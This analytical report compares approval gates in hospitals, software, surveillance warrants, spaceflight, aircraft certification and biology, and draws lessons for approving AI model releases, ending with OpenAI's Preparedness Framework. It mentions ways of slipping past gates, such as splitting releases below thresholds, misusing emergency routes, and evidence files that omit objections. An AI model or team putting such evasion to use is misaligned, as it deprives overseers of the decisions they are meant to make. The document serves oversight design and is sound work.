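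The researchers replaced the original approval rule with a modified one, which required a pharmacist to approve the drug after the first dose. Four hospitals each used this rule for six months and review after about 72 hours for another six. Two hospitals started with each arrangement, but they were not assigned at random. Across both periods, pharmacists assessed the treatment of 2,692 patients who received any of three antibiotics. Neither arrangement gave the pharmacist full control, and doctors followed all of the pharmacist's recommendations in 64% of cases under modified approval and 54% under later review.

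During the review period, the hospitals recorded 925 days of antibiotic treatment per 1,000 patient-days, 40 fewer than in the same months a year earlier (95% confidence interval 9 to 72 fewer). During modified approval they recorded 931, 4 more than a year earlier (95% confidence interval 56 fewer to 65 more).

Anderson and colleagues conclude that review was the more effective strategy, but their data support this only weakly. Antibiotic use was almost the same under both arrangements, and review showed a larger fall mainly because use had been higher in the earlier months used for comparison. The interval for modified approval also includes a fall as large as the one under review. The trial covered only four hospitals, but it gives some evidence that later review reduced antibiotic use.

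Later review might work better, though, because laboratories have often identified the bacteria by the third day. Pharmacists had these results for 53% of reviews at 72 hours and 28% of reviews soon after the first dose. They judged 41% of treatments inappropriate at 72 hours and 20% at the earlier review, and the later reviews more often led doctors to stop a drug or switch to a narrower one. No second expert checked the pharmacists' judgements, so some of the difference could reflect how they saw their task.

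In a survey, 25 of 80 doctors also said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with a pharmacist. AI teams could similarly avoid approval by splitting a release into small changes that each fall below the threshold. A company should therefore monitor changes just below the threshold as well as those submitted for approval.

Another trial did test strict preauthorisation. Tamma and colleagues, in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention* (2017), studied four medical teams at a large academic hospital. Two teams worked under preauthorisation and two under later review for four months, and after a month's break they swapped. According to Anderson and colleagues' summary, antibiotic use fell and treatment followed guidelines more often under later review, but inappropriate first prescriptions were more common than under preauthorisation.

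Mehta and colleagues (2014) found the opposite for total use. When a hospital replaced preauthorisation with later review, use rose by nearly 10 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days each month, and patients stayed longer. They compared two periods at one hospital, so other changes over time could have contributed. Tamma and colleagues ran both arrangements at the same time, which makes their comparison more convincing, even with only four teams.

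Hospitals in Calgary stopped using preauthorisation in May 2022, when they introduced a new records system and the province standardised its rules. The change was not a response to rising or falling antibiotic use, which makes before-and-after figures easier to interpret. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) compared the two years before the change with the eight months after it, using Edmonton's hospitals, which did not have preauthorisation, as a control.

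Overall use of the restricted drugs rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Use of one drug rose significantly and use of two others fell, but none of these changes remained significant after the researchers accounted for the controls. When pharmacists later reviewed 133 patients on restricted drugs over about four weeks, they found only 13 who needed a change.

The Calgary gate may have had little effect, or doctors may have learned good habits from it that lasted after it ended. Zeggil and colleagues note that infectious-disease teams were already following many of the patients, so some expert oversight continued without the gate. Eight months is too short to tell whether habits would fade, and a non-significant result does not rule out a moderate effect. An AI company that suspended its gate and saw no change in what its teams released would face the same ambiguity, with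 far fewer cases to learn from.

The practical lessons from the hospitals apply best to restricted access. An approver has to be available when the decision is due, or people will resist the approval requirement or bypass it. The extra laboratory results available at 72 hours also strengthen the case for reviewing a restricted trial mainly after launch, with only a light check beforehand.

The comparison is much weaker for published weights. A company cannot recall them, whereas a doctor can change a prescription the next day, although this does not undo any resistance that earlier doses may have encouraged. The first decision therefore matters more for weights, and in Tamma and colleagues' trial first decisions were better under preauthorisation. But the experts in that trial were judging familiar drugs, with established guidelines and experience from many similar patients, and someone deciding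 whether to publish a new model's weights has much less experience to draw on.

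## Records of routine approvals in software and surveillance

Financial firms change their software far more often than AI companies release models, and they record which changes go wrong. In 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of more than a million changes that firms had made to their live systems in 2019. Most of the data came from 23 wholesale, retail and insurance firms.

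About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, such as an outage. This rate is approximate because the FCA gives two totals for all incidents, 13,767 and nearly 20,000. Firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, and those caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%.

Major changes usually need approval from a change advisory board, a committee that assesses, authorises and schedules changes. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards were an effective check and suggested that many work more like "flight control", which keeps planes from colliding but does not inspect them.

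Major changes are riskier to begin with, so their higher incident rate does not show that the boards failed. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts. Emergency changes, which skip or speed up some of the checks, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time. The FCA points out that an emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, so staff may not log a further fault separately. The low rate therefore does not show that lighter approval is safer.

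A board can screen changes well and still approve more than 90% of them. If 4% of proposed major changes would cause an incident, a perfect board would approve the other 96%. A board's effectiveness depends on which changes it refuses. Suppose the boards refused 5 of every 100 major changes, and 3.8% of the other 95, or about 3.6, caused incidents. If the refused changes would have failed at the same rate, the boards prevented only about 0.2 incidents, or 5% of those that would otherwise have occurred. If half of the refused changes would have failed, the boards prevented 2.5 incidents, or about 41%. The FCA's figures are consistent with both cases, so they don't show how many incidents the boards prevented.

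The number of changes is a simpler reason to doubt that the boards examined much. The firms averaged about 3,000 major changes a year, or nearly 60 a week. A board that reviewed all of them in a two-hour weekly meeting would have about two minutes for each, which is enough to notice that two changes clash but not to question the test results. Such a board has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, while the teams have real authority.

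The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. It took this as a sign that robust governance helps. However, governance covers much more than approval boards, and old arrangements are not necessarily strict. Incidents may also have led firms to adopt newer arrangements, since firms told the FCA that they reviewed their governance after studying what had gone wrong. The more successful firms also relied less on outdated technology, and a sample of 23 is too small to separate these influences with much confidence.

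### External approval and peer review

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme at Google, surveys people who work in software about how their organisations approve changes and how well those organisations deliver them. In its 2019 report, DORA found that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

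According to DORA, waiting for approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches. A large batch does more damage when it fails and is probably more likely to fail. Managers often respond to failures by adding more approvals, which lengthens the wait and makes the batches even larger. The FCA's data support part of this explanation, since firms with smaller and more frequent releases had fewer failures. However, firms that did more of their development by DevOps methods, in which the same engineers build and run the software, had slightly higher failure rates, although the FCA thought its sample was too small for a definite conclusion.

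A survey taken at one time cannot show that external approval causes poor performance. An organisation with old, fragile systems may suffer more failures and add approval boards because of them. Respondents who resent the boards may also exaggerate their harm, and the survey could have missed a real benefit. A better test would follow organisations that dropped external approval for unrelated reasons, as Calgary's hospitals did with restricted antibiotics.

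DORA recommends that another developer review each change while the team is still working on it, and that automated tests check every change before release. Monitoring then catches problems that get through. Peer review satisfies the common regulatory requirement that nobody approve their own work. Teams should also identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely, because a process that treats all changes alike wastes attention on trivial ones. The FCA is less confident about peer review, which it describes as prone to human error. A colleague on the same team probably understands a change better than a distant manager, but is also more likely to share its author's blind spots.

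DORA would keep the boards for other work, including coordination between teams and decisions that trade speed to market against business risk. Whether to give the public access to a model that writes exploits is such a decision. DORA's findings therefore count against having senior people check technical details, but not against having them decide on a release.

The software evidence also concerns a different kind of failure, one that mostly disrupts the firm's own service and that the firm can usually fix by restoring the previous version. A model that ran perfectly while helping criminals break into hospitals would count as a successful change. The findings therefore apply best to frequent, reversible steps, such as small adjustments to a filter, and have little bearing on published weights. For such adjustments, peer review and automated tests may well work better than a weekly committee.

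### The double lock

Surveillance warrants are closer to dual-use releases, because a wrongful approval harms people outside the organisation who may never find out. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the most intrusive warrants need two approvals, known as the double lock. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a Secretary of State approves the warrant first, followed by a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. For some police warrants, a senior officer takes the minister's place. The commissioner reviews the first decision on the principles a court would apply in judicial review, rather than deciding the case afresh, which probably makes refusals less common. Federal wiretaps in the United States also need a senior official's approval before a judge's.

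The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects how agencies use their powers. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioners refused 13 of the about 7,200 applications they ruled on in 2024, or roughly 0.2%. Ten of the 13 were applications for warrants, and three were requests to keep material covered by legal privilege. The commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, and approved most of these after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application.

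Eight of the refusals were for warrants to hack into particular devices, and only one was for a warrant to intercept communications, although the two types of warrant were about equally numerous. An extract from IPCO's 2019 report, held by GUARDINT, describes a similar pattern. That year the commissioners refused several police applications for "thematic" hacking warrants, which cover more than one target, and asked for more information about others. IPCO later reviewed thematic warrants because agencies were interpreting the legal categories inconsistently. Refusals may therefore be most common where the rules are unsettled, and an average over thousands of familiar cases would hide this. If the same is true of AI, an approver should refuse or question releases of new capabilities more often than routine updates.

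*Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) attributes IPCO's small number of refusals to careful preparation by the agencies and rigour by the commissioners. IPCO was judging its own work, but the agencies' behaviour gives some independent support to the claim about preparation. For example, before a new type of authorisation became available in 2024, the intelligence agencies sent IPCO some draft applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined the categories. If the agencies fixed those problems before applying, the improvement would not appear in the refusal figures.

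Undercover policing shows that reviewers can examine cases closely and still refuse none. Police need a commissioner's approval to keep an officer undercover beyond 12 months. IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report before each renewal. From 2020 to 2024, commissioners approved 482 of these renewals and refused none. Because inspectors visit every operation, they can get problems fixed before the commissioner decides.

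In 2024, the prison service obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance, which covers methods such as hidden microphones in homes. IPCO later heavily criticised the application. It did not clearly describe the planned surveillance or the equipment, did not identify where the equipment would go, and made no provision for someone switching it on by accident. The Secretary of State had reportedly received an oral briefing, but the rules required these details in writing. IPCO found these faults only when it read the file afterwards, and the authorisation counts the same in the approval rate as a well-prepared one.

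Reviewers also need access to the documents behind an application. During an inspection in November 2023, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) learned that applications for some overseas operations relied on Foreign Office assessments it had not seen. The Foreign Secretary refused to release them, and his department argued that a summary of his conclusions was enough. The commissioner then formally requested them under his power to compel disclosure, and a new Foreign Secretary handed them over in September 2024. Someone approving an AI release without that power would have had to accept the summary.

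### Reading an approval rate

Suppose an AI company's approver has approved all 50 releases that reached her. An approver who refused 5% of cases on average would still approve 50 in a row about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). By the rule of thumb for rare events, 50 cases without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 6%. For a bank's change board with 3,000 cases and no refusals, the limit would be 0.1%, so we could be confident that it almost never refuses, but we still would not know why.

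A high approval rate can mean that the approver is rubber-stamping, that proposers prepare well, or that they withdraw weak cases before a decision. Other records can help to tell these apart:

| Record | Rubber-stamping | Good preparation | Weak cases withdrawn early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after the approver's questions | Few, mostly clerical | Few | More at the draft stage |
| Withdrawals and dropped drafts | Few | Few | Many |
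| Conditions on approval | None, or standard wording | Specific to the case | Specific to the case |
| Time spent on each case | Short, whatever the risk | Longer for riskier cases | Longer for riskier cases |
| Later incidents | About as many as without a gate | Few | Few |

IPCO's figures on communications data show how much a refusal count can miss. Communications data covers who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. Requests for it do not go through the double lock, and IPCO staff decide most of them. In 2024, they approved about 91% of the applications they decided and rejected only 65, but they sent 29,129 back for more work, nearly 450 for every rejection. Authorities withdrew another 8,558 applications before a decision.

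The trend in rejections is just as misleading, because it suggests that the approval process had almost stopped working. Rejections fell from 244 to 65 between 2020 and 2024, even though applications rose by 45%. But staff still returned 9% of the applications they decided, compared with 11% in 2020, and withdrawals almost tripled.

Returned applications should also be sorted by the reason for their return. About 30% of the reasons staff gave in 2024 concerned whether the request was necessary or proportionate, the central legal tests. Another 20% concerned dates and times or a single tick-box. An AI company that counts changes made after questions should likewise separate substantive changes, such as a stronger filter or a smaller group of users, from corrected typing errors. Conditions on approval should be sorted too, because a condition that appears in every approval is little evidence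 of how any one case was examined.

Time spent is harder to fake in bulk because it has an upper limit. In October 2024, IPCO cut the number of judicial commissioners from 15 to 13 and each commissioner's working days from 90 to 80 a year. At the 2024 workload, the remaining commissioners would have to decide about seven applications a day even if they did nothing else, which leaves roughly an hour for each. An hour could be ample for a routine renewal but too little for a novel bulk warrant, so a useful record would show how review time varies with risk. A company should also record examination time separately from waiting time, since a file that sat in a queue for three weeks may have received ten minutes of attention.

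Urgent cases should be counted separately because they skip some or all of the prior check. Under the double lock's urgent procedure, a warrant takes effect before a commissioner reviews it. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner may order the collected material destroyed. In 2024, agencies used this procedure for about 19% of device-hacking warrants and 9% of interception warrants.

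Some of this urgency is probably genuine, but people also misuse fast approval routes. By April 2024, authorities were marking 25% of their communications data applications for a decision within six hours, more than double the share in 2019. IPCO's inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label, and the share fell to 18% by November after IPCO raised the problem with them. In the FCA's review, emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. People could also misuse an emergency exception to a release rule, particularly at a company that fears a competitor will launch first.

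Later incidents are the most direct evidence of wrongful approvals, but the number found depends on how hard people look. MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, reported 113 errors involving bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43 the year before. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) attributed the rise to stricter auditing and said that most of the errors were typing mistakes. Severity therefore matters more than the total. Serious errors are those that cause a person significant harm. IPCO found none in 2024 but counted four in its report for 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). In the Financial Conduct Authority's review, technology changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed but 24% of the most severe ones.

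Some harm also occurs after a sound approval. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reported that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had lost track of thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and similar devices. Some may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. The warrants for that data could all have been justified, and a stricter commissioner would not have prevented the losses. In a restricted AI trial, a vetted customer could lose a list of working exploits in the same way, so the company needs to inspect how customers store the model's output.

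A low number of incidents does not prove that the approver is doing a good job, because a careful team can have few incidents even with a careless approver. The clearest way to check the approver's work is to have someone independent reread approved files, as IPCO's inspectors did with the prison service's application, or to submit deliberately flawed files and see whether the approver notices. A bank with 3,000 major changes a year can do this only for a sample. An AI company with 50 releases has too few for its approval rate to mean much, but an outsider could reread every file.

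## Case histories from spaceflight, aircraft certification and dual-use biology

After a disaster, official investigators read the whole approval file and question the people who signed it. Their inquiries show in detail how approvers can follow a careful procedure and still approve something they should have refused.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about this warning.

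NASA's approval process had four levels. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. NASA's project managers then certified the parts to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. The project managers for the boosters worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. A management team met the day before launch to deal with any new problems.

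NASA followed this procedure for Challenger, but the evidence file left out the most important problem, the O-rings. Since 1982, NASA had classed them as parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a main seal failed on an earlier flight, the agency placed a launch constraint on later flights, which required someone to resolve or waive the problem before each one. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers, and the readiness reviews for Challenger produced several inches of paper that did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich's office also kept a log of flight anomalies, but the log omitted O-ring erosion because the booster project did not count it as an anomaly.

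On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight also had the worst leak past a main seal. The engineers raised the problem with Marshall by telephone at 5.45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions, and later told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

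A second, longer call began at 8.45 pm. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Someone objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

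Hardy's last remark meant that Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation. Instead, its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that it was having no effect. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the final decision without the engineers. When the company rejoined the call and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

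Senior officials heard little or nothing of this argument. Around 11.30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would collect the used boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 am, they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the matter was settled. Lucas, who was not in the chain of approval, saw Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch and did not tell Moore or Aldrich. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

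Moore and Aldrich had formal authority over the launch, but the people who chose what to tell them effectively controlled the decision. Thiokol's signed recommendation may have made matters worse, because it gave the company's final position without showing that its engineers still disagreed. An AI company's evidence file could mislead an approver in the same way if it recorded that the security team supported a release, but not that the team had first opposed it. The file should therefore record withdrawn objections, who withdrew them and why.

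### The burden of proof

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "the roles kind of switched", and that he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the boosters would not work. When NASA's staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could only say that the conditions were worse than any in Thiokol's experience. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held on the day of the launch.

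The engineers should not have needed such proof. Suppose that postponing the launch until warmer weather would have removed the danger, and that losing the shuttle and its crew would have been 1,000 times as bad as postponing. Postponing is then the better choice whenever the probability of a loss is above 1 in 1,000. Mulloy's 24 successful flights could not show that the risk was anywhere near that low, since 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 12%. None of those flights had launched with O-rings as cold as Challenger's would be.

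Thiokol's and NASA's records contained better evidence. The people on the call had compared a bad leak at 53°F with a smaller one at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how two of the Commission's investigators, neither an engineer, later analysed all the launches, including those without damage. The O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

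NASA formally had a gate, since nobody could launch until Moore's review had approved the flight. But once the flight was approved, the engineers had to make a case for stopping it, so in practice the process worked as a veto. The same could happen at an AI company if an approver signed off on a model two weeks before launch and a tester then found a possible way around its filters. A gate has to require new approval when important new evidence arrives.

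### Two explanations of the same decision

The Commission blamed managers at Marshall for tending to keep serious problems to themselves instead of reporting them upwards, and managers at Thiokol for reversing the company's recommendation to please a major customer. It also traced the accident to the design of the joint, and found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

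According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan chose the Challenger case because it looked like typical misconduct, but changed her mind after reading the original documents. She argues that the managers broke no rules, and that NASA's procedures required some of the actions the Commission considered violations.

Diane Vaughan explains NASA's decision to launch Challenger by the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have considered a warning. When O-ring damage first appeared, engineers treated it as an increased risk, analysed it, fixed what seemed to be a local cause and declared the remaining risk acceptable. The next few flights often came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each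 decision looked reasonable, but together they greatly increased the damage NASA was willing to fly with.

Outside reviewers did not correct this, although their job was to find flaws in the engineers' analysis. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers relied on briefings and could challenge only what the booster team presented. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the way an organisation divides its work can hide a problem even when nobody is trying to conceal it.

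Mulloy and Aldrich disagreed about whether Marshall had to report the argument the night before the launch. Mulloy said it did not, because the cold violated no launch rule and required no waiver. Aldrich told the Commission that critical problems clearly had to come to him, but assumed that Marshall's managers had not considered this one important enough. The reporting rule therefore depended on the judgement of the people it was supposed to constrain. If they had come to see O-ring damage as normal, they could follow the rule honestly and still report nothing.

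But normalised deviance does not excuse everyone. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson complains that she treats the disaster as the routine work of administrators following bureaucratic habit. Some evidence supports him. Reinartz's deputy twice suggested warning Aldrich, so at least one person with the same background and information thought the matter should go higher. The best explanation probably combines the two accounts, in that years of accepted damage made the warning seem weak, but individual managers still chose not to pass it on.

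NASA changed who had authority over launches and what information they used to decide. Under the rules in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, only the shuttle programme's director could approve or waive a launch constraint, and the final readiness review had to consider every constraint. Safety staff could propose constraints and attended the main meetings, which now had formal minutes. Contractors and project managers had to confirm their readiness again the day before launch. NASA also created a separate safety organisation after the Commission recommended one that reported directly to the agency's head.

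In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that investigators found a "broken safety culture" with echoes of Challenger and called for an independent engineering authority. These findings fit Vaughan's theory but are not independent support for it, because she wrote most of the investigators' chapter on history as a cause, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

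The shuttle programme's 113 launches up to and including Columbia's last were too few to show whether the stricter approval process introduced after Challenger made flying safer, so the loss of Columbia does not prove that the reforms were useless. The programme had one loss in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, which is a lower rate. But if the risk had been the same throughout, at least one of the two losses would have fallen in the first 25 flights about 40% of the time.

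### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, because the aircraft was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). When the FAA amends a certificate, it concentrates on what has changed since earlier versions.

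The FAA delegates some of this work to manufacturers. It authorises them to set up units of their own employees, who check parts of the design against safety standards and sign findings on the FAA's behalf. These employees often know the aircraft better than government engineers do, and the FAA has too few staff to replace them. But they work for a company that wants its aircraft approved. The FAA decides which findings to keep for itself, and can do this well only if it knows which parts of the design are new or dangerous.

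One such part was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. Boeing first designed the software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its report, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it. A jury later acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud.

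The settlement also stated that other Boeing employees had described the wider role of MCAS to different FAA staff, who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. So, much as some people at NASA knew about the O-rings, some people at the FAA knew about the change, but the people deciding what pilots should learn did not.

Boeing's safety analysis in effect relied on pilots responding quickly and correctly to a fault in software most of them had never heard of. Business Jet Traveler's summary of the House committee's final report lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes, along with production pressure.

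A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, so review after the first crash did not prevent the second. The House committee that investigated the crashes blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but Boeing's admissions support the report's account of what the company withheld.

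In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but required them to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can override a pilot. For the most critical design features, the FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates any findings of compliance. It must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. Most of these changes are meant to give the FAA better information and protect the people who supply it, rather than add another approval step.

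Like the manufacturers' units, the teams that test models inside AI companies know the product best and work for the company that wants to sell it. The MAX case suggests that an approver who relies on an AI company's testers should personally check the assumptions behind their conclusions, such as how quickly staff would notice someone misusing a model.

### The H5N1 papers and US review of dangerous biology

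The case from dual-use biology did not involve a disaster. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. The results could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but the methods might also help someone start a pandemic, and a scientific paper, like a model's weights, cannot be recalled after publication.

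In December 2011, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions of both papers but leave out the details. Its review was advisory and could not stop either paper, but the journals waited. In March 2012, after studying revised manuscripts and hearing more from the scientists, the board changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year.

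The board had better grounds for its reversal than Thiokol did. Its members had three months and revised manuscripts, whereas Thiokol's managers reversed their position in half an hour, using test results the company already had. The board also had fewer options by then, because nobody had found a practical way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them. Without a workable form of restricted access, an approver must either release everything or withhold it from people who could use it well.

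*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) recounts how the Dutch government objected to publication and required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before publishing. Officials have since proposed export licences for AI model weights. The government later granted Fouchier the licence, but by then he had already described his main result at a conference, and the Dutch rule did not cover Kawaoka's work in Wisconsin. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside without settling whether scientific papers need a licence.

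Nobody has shown that the papers caused an outbreak, but supporting their publication could still have been wrong. In 2012, a third of the board's voting members thought Fouchier's paper was still too risky to publish.

US policy later put more emphasis on reviewing experiments before they begin, when a refusal can still prevent dangerous knowledge from being produced. Under a federal policy issued in May 2024, scientists seeking government funding first assess whether their work falls into one of two categories. The first covers research with listed pathogens and toxins that could produce certain dangerous results, such as making a vaccine useless. The second covers work that could make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous. A review body at the scientist's institution checks the assessment and helps write a plan to reduce the risks, and the funding agency must approve the plan.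 The agency's parent department must also review work in the second category.

This arrangement gives the research two or three sets of reviewers, but the process still starts with the scientist who wants to do the work. A scientist who does not see the danger may never submit the project to the other reviewers. The policy also applies mainly through federal funding, so privately funded laboratories can largely avoid it.

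On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In the meantime, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making pathogens more infectious or harmful. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so institutions still had a policy that the government had decided to change.

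Unlike a gate, a suspension stops every project in its class without examining each one. This prevents wrongful approvals within that class, but it also delays projects that a careful reviewer would have allowed. The number of these projects depends on how broadly officials interpret "dangerous", so an unclear definition can delay nearly as many of them as a strict one.

### Why disaster inquiries can mislead

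These cases show that a contractor can withdraw its objection under pressure, that a regulator's offices can fail to share what they know with each other, and that a reviewer can lose the option of restricted access. An approver can check for each of these problems without knowing how common it is.

The cases cannot show how often gates work, because people rarely investigate disasters that were avoided. NASA's management team called off Challenger's planned launch on 27 January because of strong crosswinds. That decision may have prevented an accident that day or made no difference, and no commission ever studied it. Likewise, manufacturers' employees had done certification work for the FAA for decades while flying became much safer, but Congress's 18-month investigation did not examine the aircraft they certified well.

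Inquiries can also mistake ordinary conditions for causes. Hardy told the Commission that the argument the night before the launch resembled discussions before many other flights, and Vaughan herself describes the features behind structural secrecy as common to all organisations. If successful launches had the same paperwork, deadlines and disagreements, those features alone cannot explain why this one failed. Testimony about what people would have done is also uncertain. Lucas and the launch director both said they would have objected or refused if they had known more, but after seven deaths they had a strong reason to say so.

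Looking for overruled objections only before accidents is similar to the mistake the engineers on the Challenger call made when they compared only flights with damaged O-rings. To find out whether overruled objections are a warning sign, an investigator would also need to count how often people overruled objections before launches that went well. AI companies could collect this evidence by studying a few uneventful releases and refusals as thoroughly as they would an accident.

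## Approval rules and release decisions inside AI companies

OpenAI publishes its rules for approving releases and explains some of its decisions, so outsiders can compare the two. Between September and November 2026, it released several models that it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and shelved another over safety concerns. Its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew on Meta's. Some lessons from OpenAI probably apply to those companies too, but each company chooses who makes the final decision.

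### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

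The rules apply to any release that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report already covers its risks. Besides new flagship models, such releases can include publishing weights, letting customers retrain a model and adding significant features. Loosening a filter could also count, since it changes the conditions of release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides whether the rules apply in unclear cases, but someone must first notice that a case is unclear.

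OpenAI staff begin with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the results reflect what an attacker could get if the refusals failed. For each test, the company decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. The Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group considers the scores, which are not decisive, and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a test by outside experts.

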